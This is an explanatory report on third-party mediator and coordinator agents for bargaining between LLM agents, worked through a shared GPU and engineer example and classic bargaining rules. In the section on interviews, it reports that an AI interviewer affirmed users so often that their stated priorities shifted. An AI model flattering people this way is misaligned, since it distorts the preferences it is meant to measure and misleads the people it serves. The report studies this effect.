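# Mediator and coordinator agents in disputes between LLM agents with conflicting objectives

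## The setting: agents with conflicting goals and a third agent between them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions to pursue a goal someone has set. These actions may be messages, offers or commands to other programs. Some people and companies now let LLM agents bargain on their behalf. When two agents act for different people or departments, their goals can conflict. One remedy is a third AI agent between them, which may suggest a compromise, divide what is in dispute, or make the agents' moves for them.

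An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, and each agent in the dispute is a *party*. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested bargaining between agents acting for its own staff, without any third agent. According to *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell, what they would buy and at what prices, and their answers became the instructions for one agent per employee. The agents then haggled for a week, and no human could step in or approve a deal. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

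Conflict in such a market is only partial. The agent selling a bicycle wants a high price and the agent buying it wants a low one, but if the buyer would pay more than the seller's minimum, both principals can gain from a deal. A mediator depends on interests being partly shared and partly opposed, because parties with identical goals have nothing to settle, and when goals are directly opposed, any proposal that helps one party hurts the other.

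A dispute with several parts leaves more room for compromise. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude agents a say over the same diesel generators and batteries on a simulated power network. The cost agent had to keep costs down, and the resilience agent had to keep reserves up. In the evening hour the researchers chose, the cost agent wanted to run the diesel and drain the batteries, while the resilience agent wanted to save the diesel and charge the batteries. The batteries mattered more to the cost agent's objective than the diesel did, so it gave way on diesel, and the settlements clustered around very little diesel use and a modest discharge of the batteries.

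### The running example

Two teams at a company share an engineer and a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run AI models). Agent A acts for one team and agent B for the other. The agents have to divide three things, and each agent has *preference weights*, numbers summing to 100 that show how much each thing matters to its team.

| Issue | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend GPU time | 50 | 20 |
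| Weekday GPU time | 30 | 40 |
| Engineer's hours | 20 | 40 |

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is from one party's point of view. Here it is additive, so a party that gets half of an issue scores half of that issue's weight, and its scores on the three issues add up. This keeps the arithmetic short but ignores things real teams would care about, such as that an engineer may be of little use to a team with no GPU time. If the agents fail to agree, neither team gets anything and both score zero. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets without an agreement, and no party should accept less. The weights are *private information*, meaning each party knows only its own.

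The obvious compromise is to split everything in half, which gives each party 50 points, written (50, 50) with A's score first. B could score higher without A losing any points, even though the even split looks fair. Suppose A then offers its half of the weekday time and of the engineer for B's half of the weekend. A gives up 15 + 10 = 25 points and receives 25, so its score stays the same. B gives up 10 points and receives 20 + 20 = 40, which makes the outcome (50, 80).

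The 30 extra points are *joint gains*, the additional total value that parties obtain by trading issues they value differently. The new outcome is also *Pareto-efficient*, which means that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Every issue now sits with the party that gives it the greater weight, so the total of 130 cannot rise, and any further gain for one party has to come from the other. The even split fails this test, since B could gain 30 points at no cost to A. A common yardstick, which Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, use for LLM agents, is the efficiency ratio: the total value of the outcome reached, divided by the largest total available. For the even split it is 100/130, or about 77%. (A ratio of totals treats a point for A as worth the same as a point for B. Pareto efficiency needs no such comparison.)

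A might object to the trade because it does nothing for A. If A also receives a quarter of the weekday time, the outcome is (57.5, 70), and both parties do better than under the even split. There are many efficient deals of this sort, and choosing among them requires a rule about what the mediator is trying to achieve.

### Why two agents may miss the trade

Somebody has to know that A cares most about weekends and B does not to find the trade. The parties could tell each other their priorities, which would make an efficient agreement more likely, but each side could use what it learned against the other. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* centres its model of bargaining on this problem.

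A can lose by being candid about its priorities. Suppose it admits that the weekend is worth 50 to it and the rest much less. B can then offer A 60% of the weekend and nothing else, which would give A 30 points and B 88. A may well accept, because refusal brings zero. It would then score 20 points less than under the good trade that its candour revealed, and the total would drop from 130 to 118.

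*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very close to the running example. Two copies of the same model traded two resources. Each agent had additive utility and private per-unit values that summed to 100, and kept its original stock if they failed to agree. In one condition each agent learned only how the other ranked the resources, and in another it learned the other's exact values. The experiment counted extractive counteroffers, which raise the proposer's own gain while lowering both the other agent's gain and the total. In the markets where agent B had the better opportunity to make such an offer, negotiations between GPT-6 Sol agents contained an average of 0.63 of them under rankings and 1.50 under exact values. Compared with rankings, exact values raised B's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total gain and lowered A's by 22.5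 points.

So an agent has good reason to hide its exact weights from GPT-6 Sol. With other models, the result was the opposite. Across all markets, disclosing exact values lowered the total gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1% to 85.6%. Sonnet's agents also made extractive counteroffers, but they found better trades, and both sides ended up better off.

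Fear of exploitation cannot be the whole explanation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had pairs of LLM agents from two model families negotiate job offers and supplier contracts, each with five issues and hidden weights summing to 100. The agents agreed in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but the average deal left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed, close to the 23% that the even split wastes in the running example. Picking at random among the packages that both sides would have accepted would have lost 24.1%. The researchers told some pairs to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed others to mislead. If secrecy were the main obstacle, the pairs told to be truthful should have done much better. They lost 19.5%, while the pairs allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

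The agents understood each other's priorities poorly. After the talks, they named their partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Li and colleagues then showed the same transcripts to a reader with its own preference weights and varied only those weights. The reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its weights matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when they were opposite. The models were partly projecting their own preferences onto the other party. In the running example, an agent A with this habit would assume that B also wants the weekend above all, and would miss the trade available to them.

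Even an accurate picture of the other side's preferences may not be enough for an agent to negotiate well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave LLM negotiators access to their partner's preferences and found only modest effects on the outcome, which often favoured the other side. The informed agents formed early beliefs about what their partner valued and acted on them, but did not reliably get concessions on their own priorities in return. Forcing them to fill in a template of what they would give and ask for did not help either.

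LLM agents can find the trade without a mediator. In a market with two resources, GPT-6 Sol agents that knew only each other's rankings reached 97.7% of the maximum, which leaves a mediator almost nothing to add. But those agents had been given the other side's true rankings, and the task gets harder with more issues. With ten resources, GPT-5.1 agents reached 63.8% of the maximum when they knew only rankings and 80.4% when they knew exact values. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), where LLM buyers and sellers worked through 160 commercial tasks, Claude's agreements reached the Pareto frontier (the set of efficient outcomes) 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 14.5%. The case for a third agent is strongest when there are several issues and neither side has revealed its preferences.

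### What the third agent may do

The standards that let agents communicate do not help them reach good deals. Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google, governs how one company's agent discovers another's and exchanges messages with it. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that nothing in the protocol makes the resulting deal efficient, or even better for each party than no deal. Help with reaching a better deal has to come from something added on top of these standards, and designs differ in how much power they give it.

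The mildest kind of third agent is the *mediator*, which can only make proposals. Based on what it knows of A and B, it might suggest that A take the weekend and B the rest, and either can refuse. In a side experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, a third copy of the model was instructed to maximise the two agents' total gains. It proposed a trade, which went through only if each agent privately accepted. Designs differ greatly in how much the mediator can see. *SoCRATES* (2026) tests LLM mediators on disputes modelled on real public ones, and gives each LLM party a private objective, a fallback in case talks fail, and its own preferences. The mediator sees only the background, the list of topics and the conversation so far, and has to infer the parties' private information.

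A *coordinator* has more power. It collects reports from the parties and decides how to divide a shared resource. In one game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), LLM agents submit bids, and each receives a share of the resource equal to its own bid divided by the sum of all bids. If A bid 60 for the weekend and B bid 40, A would get 60% of it, and B could not refuse the split.

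The two differ in practice in what happens after a refusal. Poudel and colleagues tried both on their power network. Their mediator agent collected the parties' requests and sent back revised compromises until both sides agreed. Their other design replaced the mediator with a fixed procedure that computed a weighted average of the requests, giving more weight to a party that had been more flexible. If ten rounds passed without consensus, the last average became the result. This happened in the run they describe in detail, because the resilience agent would not move from charging the batteries to discharging them.

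A *delegation mediator* goes further and makes a party's move for it, but only if that party has chosen to delegate the move. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the idea on LLM agents, requires the mediator to publish in advance what it will do in every case. A dispute over GPUs shows why a party might delegate. In *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two teams of LLM agents each requested either a standard or a priority allocation, with no mediator. In an ordinary round, both teams gain 3 points if both request standard and lose 3 if both request priority. If only one requests priority, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Requesting priority gives a team a better score whatever the other team does, so two self-interested teams each lose 3. Suppose a delegation mediator is added that requests standard for both teams if both delegate, and priority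 for the delegating team if only one does. A team that expects the other to delegate gains 3 by delegating too and loses at least 3 by staying out. If the other team stays out, delegating gives the same result as requesting priority directly.

Unlike all of these, an arbitrator judges the merits of a particular dispute and imposes a ruling on the parties. Game theorists use "mediator" more broadly. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, apply it to anything that changes the rules of a game for the common good, including by paying the players or forbidding some of their options. In this report, "mediator" on its own means a third agent that can only make proposals.

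A mediator that knows both agents' weights can find (50, 80) by simple arithmetic. But how much must it know about each side, and who will tell it? Should it aim for the largest total, which leaves A no better off than the even split, or for something A would find easier to accept? Both agents will soon notice that what they tell the mediator affects what they get. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1983 theorem that no procedure for decentralised bargaining over private values can guarantee both an efficient result and honest reports. What can the parties gain by manipulating the mediator, and what must be given up to prevent it? And when researchers have put an AI mediator between real disputants, whether LLM agents or people, how much better were the deals?

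## What the mediator must know about each side

In the running example, the mediator only needs to know that A ranks the weekend first and B ranks it last, not the weights behind those rankings. It can then propose the weekend for A and the rest for B, which raises the total from 100 to 130 points.

With other weights, the trade still never produces a smaller total than the even split. A scores its weight for the weekend, and B scores 100 minus its weight for the weekend, so the total is 100 plus A's weight minus B's. With three issues and weights that sum to 100, the weekend must be worth at least 33⅓ points to A, because it is A's top issue, and at most 33⅓ to B, because it is B's bottom issue. The difference is therefore never negative.

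The mediator can't tell from rankings who gets the gain, though. If A's weights were 34, 33 and 33, A would still rank the weekend first, but the same trade would leave it with 34 points, 16 fewer than the even split. The mediator needs the weights to make sure that both sides gain.

### Preference weights

Suppose the mediator tries to give both parties the same score, which is one of several ideas of fairness. It starts from (50, 80) and moves a share *x* of the weekday time from B to A. A then has 50 + 30*x* points and B has 80 − 40*x*. The scores are equal when *x* is 3/7, at about 62.9 points each.

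Now suppose the mediator estimates A's weights as 70, 20 and 10. The ranking is still right, but the mediator thinks A's total is already close to B's, so it moves only a sixth of the weekday time to A. It expects each party to get about 73.3 points. B does, but A gets 55.

A wrong ranking does more damage. A mediator that mixed up the two parties would give B the weekend and A the rest, and the outcome would be (50, 20). The total of 70 is 30 points below the even split, but B might still accept because it would get zero by refusing.

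### What the weights leave out

A party's disagreement point, or fallback, determines which proposals it will accept. Suppose B's team could rent GPUs elsewhere and hire a contractor, which would be worth 75 points to it. B would now refuse (57.5, 70), and A would end up with nothing. A deal is still possible, but A can take at most an eighth of the weekday time on top of the weekend, which gives it 53.75 points. A mediator that assumes B's fallback is zero may use up its proposals on deals that B will never take. A loses out if the mediator wrongly believes B's fallback is 75, because the mediator will then never offer A more than 53.75 points.

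A mediator also needs to know how long each side will keep bargaining, because it could have every preference weight right and still propose a deal too late. In *PrefBench* (2026), a benchmark in which LLM sellers bargain with simulated buyers, the seller does not know the buyer's preference weights, the most the buyer would pay, how patient the buyer is, or the point at which the buyer walks away.

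*Hard constraints* are requirements that no gain elsewhere can make up for, such as a budget ceiling or a legal duty. Weights cannot express them. Suppose B's team has to run a backup every Sunday that takes a tenth of the weekend time. The weekend is B's least important issue, so a mediator that sees only the weights gives all of it to A. Agent B then has to refuse, and if it forgets about the backup and accepts, the deal fails on Sunday. Reserving the tenth for B would have given (45, 82), a loss of only 3 points from the total. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) includes a similar case in a dispute between roommates, where one is flexible about quiet hours except during exams, an exception that a single weight for quiet hours would not show.

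The mediator also has to know what each agent is authorized to concede without asking its principal. The agents in Anthropic's staff market could close any deal themselves, but a company may well give its agents less authority. Suppose agent A may trade GPU time freely but has to keep half of the engineer's hours. It cannot accept (50, 80), even if its team lead would have been happy to. If the mediator knows about the limit, it can leave the engineer's hours evenly split and trade the weekend for the weekdays, which gives (60, 60). Otherwise, it may take A's refusal as a sign that the engineer matters a lot to A and adjust its estimate of A's weights in the wrong direction.

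A principal can lift a limit on its agent's authority, but not a hard constraint. Here, one message asking the principal to do so could raise the total by up to 10 points, from 120 to 130. If an agent instead ignores its limits, its principal may refuse to honour the agreement.

### Asking, interviewing and listening

The quickest way to learn each party's weights, fallback and limits is to ask its agent for them. The mediator can then do the arithmetic at once. But the agent may have a reason to misreport, and even an honest one may not know the numbers. A principal is more likely to tell its agent "get us the weekends if you can, but don't lose the engineer" than to supply three weights. The agent then has to turn that sentence into numbers, and weights such as 50, 30 and 20 may look more exact than they are.

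A mediator can interview each side privately to learn priorities that nobody has written down. Human mediators often meet each side alone before the joint session, a stage called pre-mediation. But Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive talks before the session in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases.

To automate this stage, Bergen and Kraus built a pipeline of four modules, each running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A dialogue module interviews the person in eight phases. It builds rapport, explores preferences, and asks which issues matter most and where the person could give way. It then covers the other side's view, emotions, confidence and relationships before closing. It is instructed to keep messages short, generally ask one question at a time, and not offer solutions.

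During the interview, a prediction module estimates 11 parameters from the conversation, including the person's priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate, with a confidence score for each. The dialogue module uses these estimates to decide how to continue. A critic module checks every message before the person sees it and can send it back. When the interview ends, a summary module writes a report for a human mediator, who is supposed to run the joint session.

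The parties in both studies were human. In the first, 38 students each played one of three roommates in a dispute about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional human mediator. The pipeline had no information about the other two roommates, who were fictional. In the second study, 22 students used a revised version of the AI. The table shows the participants' ratings on a five-point scale before and after the conversation, and the share of messages in which the mediator affirmed what they had said.

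| Measure | First AI version | Human mediators | Revised AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 → 3.47 | 3.09 → 3.73 | 3.00 → 3.41 (not significant) |
| Confidence in a good outcome for all | 3.27 → 4.07 | 3.18 → 3.91 | 3.68 → 4.09 (not significant) |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 → 3.87 (not significant) | 2.91 → 3.82 | 3.68 → 4.41 |
| Affirming messages | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |

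For a mediator, the most important result is the accuracy of the inferences. The prediction module's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, was 0.61, which is 36% lower than the human mediators' 0.95, and the estimates improved as the conversation went on. Part of the difference may be because the humans had to lead the conversation and judge the person at the same time, while the pipeline gave these jobs to separate modules.

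The first version also affirmed people about twice as often as the human mediators did, and users found it "too positive". Participants' importance ratings for the three issues rose by 0.20 points on average after they talked to it, but fell by 0.36 points after they talked to a human mediator. An interviewer can therefore change the preferences it is trying to measure, and if every issue becomes more important to a party, concessions get harder to find.

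In the first study, the critic rejected only 2.6% of messages because each affirming message looked harmless by itself. For the second study, Bergen and Kraus told the dialogue module to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if the roommates saw things differently. They also gave the critic stricter rules and let it issue warnings, and it intervened in 22.2% of messages. Affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human level, but the gain in trust was no longer statistically significant. With only 22 people and no direct comparison of the two versions, it is hard to tell whether the less flattering interviewer earned less trust.

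Neither study included a joint session, so nobody knows whether these interviews lead to better agreements. The mediator needs answers from both sides to find a trade, because A's answers reveal that A wants the weekend but not that B can spare it. With LLM parties, the prediction module looks like the most useful part of the design, since an agent doesn't need its confidence raised. The mediator could also interview the principals directly, as Claude did with Anthropic's employees before the market opened, instead of relying on an agent's second-hand account.

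If the parties won't answer questions, the mediator can still learn from what they say and offer each other. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) measured how much a series of offers can reveal. In 3,000 simulated negotiations over a single price, the buyer had a secret budget between $2,000 and $8,000, opened below it and raised its offer each round according to a formula. Three machine-learning models, trained on earlier negotiations, estimated the budget from the bargaining. They came within $300 (5% of the range) in 82% to 83% of cases, while always guessing the middle of the range would have come that close in about 10%.

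LLM agents will be harder to read than Rani's simulated buyers, which all followed the same formula and reached exactly their budget if the talks lasted to the final round. A mediator also has to infer weights on several issues, not just one price. Because it has no stake in the dispute, it should be less prone to projecting its own preferences onto others than the negotiators Li and colleagues studied. But a mediator that only listens may get even the ranking of the issues wrong, so it makes sense to check its guess with each party before basing a proposal on it.

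### What the mediator should pass on

If both parties have answered honestly, the mediator must still decide how much each should learn about the other. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) analyses this problem when only one side has private information. In its model, the best mediator adds noise to the informed party's messages. Relaying them unchanged adds nothing, because the informed party could have sent them itself. Withholding part of a message doesn't help either, since the informed party could have left out the same part.

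A small version of the model shows why noise can help. Suppose only A knows what share of the weekend its jobs need, and any share from none to all is equally likely. B decides how much to release. B wants to release exactly what A needs, but A always wants a quarter of the weekend more than it needs. Each party's loss is the squared difference between the share B releases and the share that party wants.

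Without a mediator, A might send B one of two messages, "low" if its need is below some threshold *t* and "high" otherwise. B would respond with the average need in each range, releasing *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". A will be honest only if it is indifferent between the two messages when its need is exactly *t*. The amount it wants, *t* + 1/4, must therefore lie halfway between B's two responses, at *t*/2 + 1/4. This happens only if *t* is zero, in which case A always says "high" and B learns nothing.

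The formula in Goltsman and colleagues gives the best rule for a mediator in this case:

- If A reports a need below a sixth of the weekend, the mediator recommends releasing a quarter.
- If A reports a larger need, the mediator recommends seven twelfths with a probability of 90% and a quarter with a probability of 10%.

B is willing to follow both recommendations. When B hears "a quarter", A's need is probably small but might be large, and it averages exactly a quarter. Without the random 10%, B would know that the need was below a sixth and would release only a twelfth, which would give A a reason to exaggerate. The noise keeps the lower recommendation large enough for A to admit when it needs little. B's average squared error falls from 1/12 to 1/16, and A is better off too.

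How much a mediator adds depends on how far apart the parties are. If A wanted at most an eighth of the weekend more than it needed, two rounds of direct talk would do as well as the best mediator. If it wanted at least half the weekend more than it needed, no mediator could help. Between these limits, the best mediator does better than any finite exchange of messages.

When both sides have private information, as A and B do in the running example, the mediator can help simply by withholding what they tell it. It can combine the two reports in a way neither party could alone, without revealing either. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, studied such a case, with two states that each know privately whether they are strong or weak. A weak state that admits its weakness to a strong opponent invites a bigger demand. Admitting it to a mediator who may keep the secret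 is safer.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, turned this model into a game in which two people divide 100 points. If they fail to agree, only 70 points remain. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and two equally strong players get 35 each. In one version, each player had an even chance of being strong. The players reported their strength privately to a computer mediator, which followed a published rule:

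| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 for the strong player with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise withdraws, and they fight |

If everyone is honest, a strong player who hears "50–50" cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The probabilities are 3/7 and 4/7, so fighting would bring 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 points on average, and the player gains nothing by refusing. A weak player gains nothing by lying either. It expects 43.75 points whether it is honest or claims to be strong, because the mediator might withdraw and leave it to fight a strong opponent. In theory, 87.5% of pairs should reach a peaceful division, compared with 80% under the best rule that lets the players work out each other's reports.

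The participants, mostly students, were more honest with the mediator. Weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time when they wrote to each other and 57% of the time when they wrote to the mediator. But peace was no more common, at 57% with direct messages and 55% with the mediator. Strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 recommendations. As Casella and colleagues explain, the optimal rule leaves strong players indifferent between accepting and refusing, so they should start refusing as soon as they expect even a little lying. These results are a reason not to copy the optimal rule. A mediator might do better to make accepting somewhat better than refusing for strong players, so that it remains worthwhile when a few reports are false.

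The rule also depends on the mediator being able to commit to quitting. Hörner and colleagues point out that a mediator who cannot do so may do no better than direct talks. An LLM mediator instructed to reach agreement no matter what could not make this commitment unless its operator built in a rule for withdrawing.

The argument also applies less clearly to preference weights. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for confidential mediation in a related model where each side's secret was its own cost of fighting. A state's strength affects what both sides get from a war, while its costs affect only its own payoff. Preference weights are more like costs, since A's weights don't change what B gets from any outcome. The case for blurring is stronger for some disagreement points. Suppose a director will give everything to the team with the more urgent project if the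 agents fail to agree. Each team's urgency then affects the other's fallback, and a team with little urgency has good reason to reveal that only to the mediator.

A more practical reason to keep the weights private is that some agents exploit exact values when they learn them, as GPT-6 Sol did in the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues. Unless the mediator knows that its parties won't do this, it should propose packages without revealing the weights behind them. The packages will still reveal something, because B can infer what A cares about from a proposal that A take the whole weekend.

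### Both sides' secrets in one place

A mediator that does its job well learns the weights both parties place on the issues, as well as their fallbacks and limits, so it could do more harm with what it knows than either party could. If the mediator reveals B's fallback to A, A can push B down to it. The mediator's operator could do the same for a favoured customer.

LLM agents do not reliably keep information private. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested LLM agents that held private information while they negotiated with each other. In one condition, the agents had to work out what was sensitive, and in another they received explicit instructions. The agents revealed private items in part more often than in full, but a partial hint can be enough for the other side to infer the rest. These agents were parties to the negotiation. A mediator has even more chances to reveal private information, because it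 has to use what one side told it when it makes a proposal to the other.

One response is to keep the data with its owner. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes agents that run on the user's device and use cryptography to protect private limits. Another technique, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In principle, A and B could use it to find the (50, 80) trade without a mediator seeing their weights. But it suits a sum over six numbers better than an interview, where a language model normally has to read the answers.

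Even when the numbers are hidden, an agent's behaviour can reveal them. The design for on-device agents has this weakness too, since large early concessions followed by small ones can give away a party's limit. Rani had the simulated buyers add random noise to their offers, mostly in the early rounds. The models then guessed the budget correctly in only 33% to 40% of cases, though part of that drop may be because they were trained on negotiations without noise. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and the talks took 1.43 times as long. Noise that hides an agent's limits from the other party also hides them from a mediator that is trying to learn them by listening.

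A simpler protection is to collect less information. In the running example, the mediator can begin with rankings alone and propose that A take the weekend and B the rest. If A objects that this leaves it no better off than an even split, the mediator can privately ask each side whether it would accept a further change, such as moving a quarter of the weekday time to A. If both say yes, the dispute settles at (57.5, 70), and the mediator will not have seen a full set of weights or either side's fallback.

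## The overall goal and the choice of a compromise

The mediator reached (57.5, 70) by moving a quarter of the weekday time to A, but it could have moved a sixth or two fifths instead. Even with every weight and both fallbacks, a mediator cannot determine which share to propose until someone gives it a goal.

### One organisation or several

The two teams in the running example belong to one company, so the company's interests can override those of both teams. Suppose a director estimates that each of A's points is worth $3,000 to the company and each of B's $1,000. The (50, 80) deal is then worth $230,000, while giving everything to A is worth $300,000. B's team would get nothing, which matters only as far as the director cares, perhaps because people might quit. Agent B has no reason of its own to accept such a deal, but the director can tell it to.

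A director who wants a high total and also some fairness has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, describe a central arbitrator (a coordinator, in the terms used here) that maximises

(1 − β) × total utility + β × fairness,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The agents in this framework are not LLMs. They learn from rewards how much each action is worth to them in the long run and report those values to the arbitrator.

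We can apply the formula to the running example by counting a point for either team equally and measuring fairness as minus the gap between the two scores. Starting from (50, 80), moving a share *x* of the weekday time to A lowers the total by 10*x* points and narrows the gap by 70*x*. If β is above 1/8, the move raises the formula's value until the scores are equal. With β at 0.1 the arbitrator would choose (50, 80), and with β at 0.2 it would choose (62.9, 62.9). This small change in β lowers B's team's score by 17 points, so the director should choose β deliberately rather than leave it to whoever installs the software.

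If A and B work for separate companies, no director can make this choice for both, and A's gain does not compensate B's company. Tewolde and colleagues study self-interested LLM agents that share no goal, so their standard suits this case. Under it, a mechanism should make it possible for every player to do better than it would without the mechanism. This rules out very little in the running example, because the efficient deals range from nearly everything for B to nearly everything for A, and all of them give both agents more than the fallback of zero.

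### Three rules for choosing a deal

Let *a* and *b* be the two parties' scores, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ what they would score without an agreement. Three common rules are:

- The utilitarian sum: maximise *a* + *b*.
- The Nash product: maximise (*a* − *a*₀) × (*b* − *b*₀).
- The equal-gain rule: find the highest scores for which *a* − *a*₀ = *b* − *b*₀.

In the running example, *a*₀ and *b*₀ are zero. If A takes the whole weekend and a share *x* of the weekday time, the scores are *a* = 50 + 30*x* and *b* = 80 − 40*x*. Their sum, 130 − 10*x*, is largest when *x* is zero, at (50, 80). Their product, 4,000 + 400*x* − 1,200*x*², is largest when *x* is 1/6, at (55, 73.3). The equal-gain rule gives the equal scores worked out earlier, (62.9, 62.9), where *x* is 3/7.

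In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) listed four conditions that a fair bargain between two equally skilled bargainers should meet, and showed that only maximising the product meets them all. The bargain should be efficient. If the situation is symmetric, both parties should get the same. Changing the units in which one party measures its utility should not change which deal they choose. And if the parties would choose a deal from a large set, they should still choose it after some of the other deals are removed.

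The running example illustrates the proof. Dividing A's scores by 55 and B's by 73.3 only changes the units. The Nash deal becomes (1, 1), and no available deal has a total above 2. If every pair of scores with a total of up to 2 were available, the situation would be symmetric, and the only fair and efficient bargain would be (1, 1). The real set of deals is smaller but still includes (1, 1), so the answer stays the same.

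In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter nine objects. Under the product rule, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. As part of the deal, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. Maximizing the product can lower the total, but it avoids leaving one side with very little. *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) explains that with two parties, the Nash deal always lies between the deal that maximizes the sum and the deal that gives both sides equal gains.

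### What each rule assumes about the scores

The sum rule adds A's points to B's. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced the equal-gain rule, which sets the two parties' points equal. Both rules make sense only if a point means the same for each party. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) contrasts this view with Nash's, in which comparing one party's points with the other's is meaningless.

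When gains are measured in dollars, using the director's estimates, the sum rule gives everything to A. The equal-gain rule shifts resources toward B, because A needs fewer of them to reach the same dollar gain. A gets 59% of the weekend and nothing else, which is worth 29.4 of A's original points, while B gets 88.2. The Nash deal stays at (55, 73.3), because tripling one side's numbers triples every product, so the same deal still has the largest one.

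Asking each party for weights that sum to 100 fixes the exchange rate between their utilities, because getting everything is then worth 100 points to each side, whether a team would close without the GPUs or would merely like some more. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2009) studies a version of the sum rule that rescales the parties' utilities in this way before adding them. This rescaling is reasonable when nobody can say whose need is greater, but a mediator that uses it assumes that the needs are equal. Measuring in money would also be a choice, and under the sum rule it would favour whichever principal could afford to pay more.

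The Nash product doesn't require comparing the parties, but it requires more information about each of them. Nash's utilities describe how people choose between gambles. A weight of 50 for the weekend means that A would be equally happy with a guaranteed weekend or a coin toss between everything and nothing. A team that calls the weekend "half of what we care about" may still prefer the guaranteed weekend to the coin toss.

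The Nash rule gives less to cautious parties. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through a negotiation in which the European Union wants a candidate country to charge a low tariff on its goods and the candidate wants a high one. If neither side minds risk, the rule sets the tariff halfway between the two extremes. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk, the tariff falls to a third of the way up the range. A small company that can't risk the talks failing would likewise get less, though it needs no less.

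### Kalai, Smorodinsky and the starting point

The most contested of Nash's conditions is that removing deals that were not chosen does not change the result. Suppose A and B have only two issues to divide, GPU time and the engineer. A's weights are 75 and 25, and B's are 25 and 75. The Nash rule gives each party the issue it values more, so each scores 75. Now suppose the weights change to 100 and 0 for A and to 30 and 70 for B. For any given score for A, B can now score at least as high as before. Yet under the new Nash deal A scores 100 and B scores 70, which is 5 points less than B had before.

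Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule without this flaw. It gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain from any deal the other would still accept. In the two-issue case, both get 76.9. When the two maximum gains are equal, equal fractions are equal gains, so the rule gives the same result as the equal-gain rule. This is true in the running example, where either party could at best get all 100 points.

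The two rules recommend different compromises when the maximum gains are unequal. The table shows what each rule recommends from three starting points: the usual fallback of zero, an even split that both teams feel entitled to, and the earlier case in which B could get 75 points' worth of GPUs and labour elsewhere.

| Rule | No deal gives (0, 0) | No deal gives (50, 50) | No deal gives (0, 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
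| Utilitarian sum | (50, 80) | (50, 80) | (50, 80) |
| Nash product | (55, 73.3) | (61.3, 65) | (31.3, 87.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (62.9, 62.9) | (61.3, 65) | (28.9, 88.4) |
| Equal gains | (62.9, 62.9) | (62.9, 62.9) | (17.9, 92.9) |

With a fallback of zero, the choice of rule changes A's score by at most 13 points. B's outside option lowers A's score by 24 points under the Nash rule and 45 under the equal-gain rule. It is therefore more important for a mediator to estimate the fallbacks well than to perfect its choice of rule. The sum rule ignores fallbacks, so it would still recommend (50, 80) if B could get 85 elsewhere, and B would refuse. Its users have to limit it to deals that both sides would accept.

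The table also shows why the parties should agree on a rule before anyone calculates a deal. In the first column, A does best under equal gains and B does best under the sum. Once they have seen the numbers, each can defend the rule that favours it as a matter of principle.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky deal may be closer than the Nash deal to what people consider fair. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes nearer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal.

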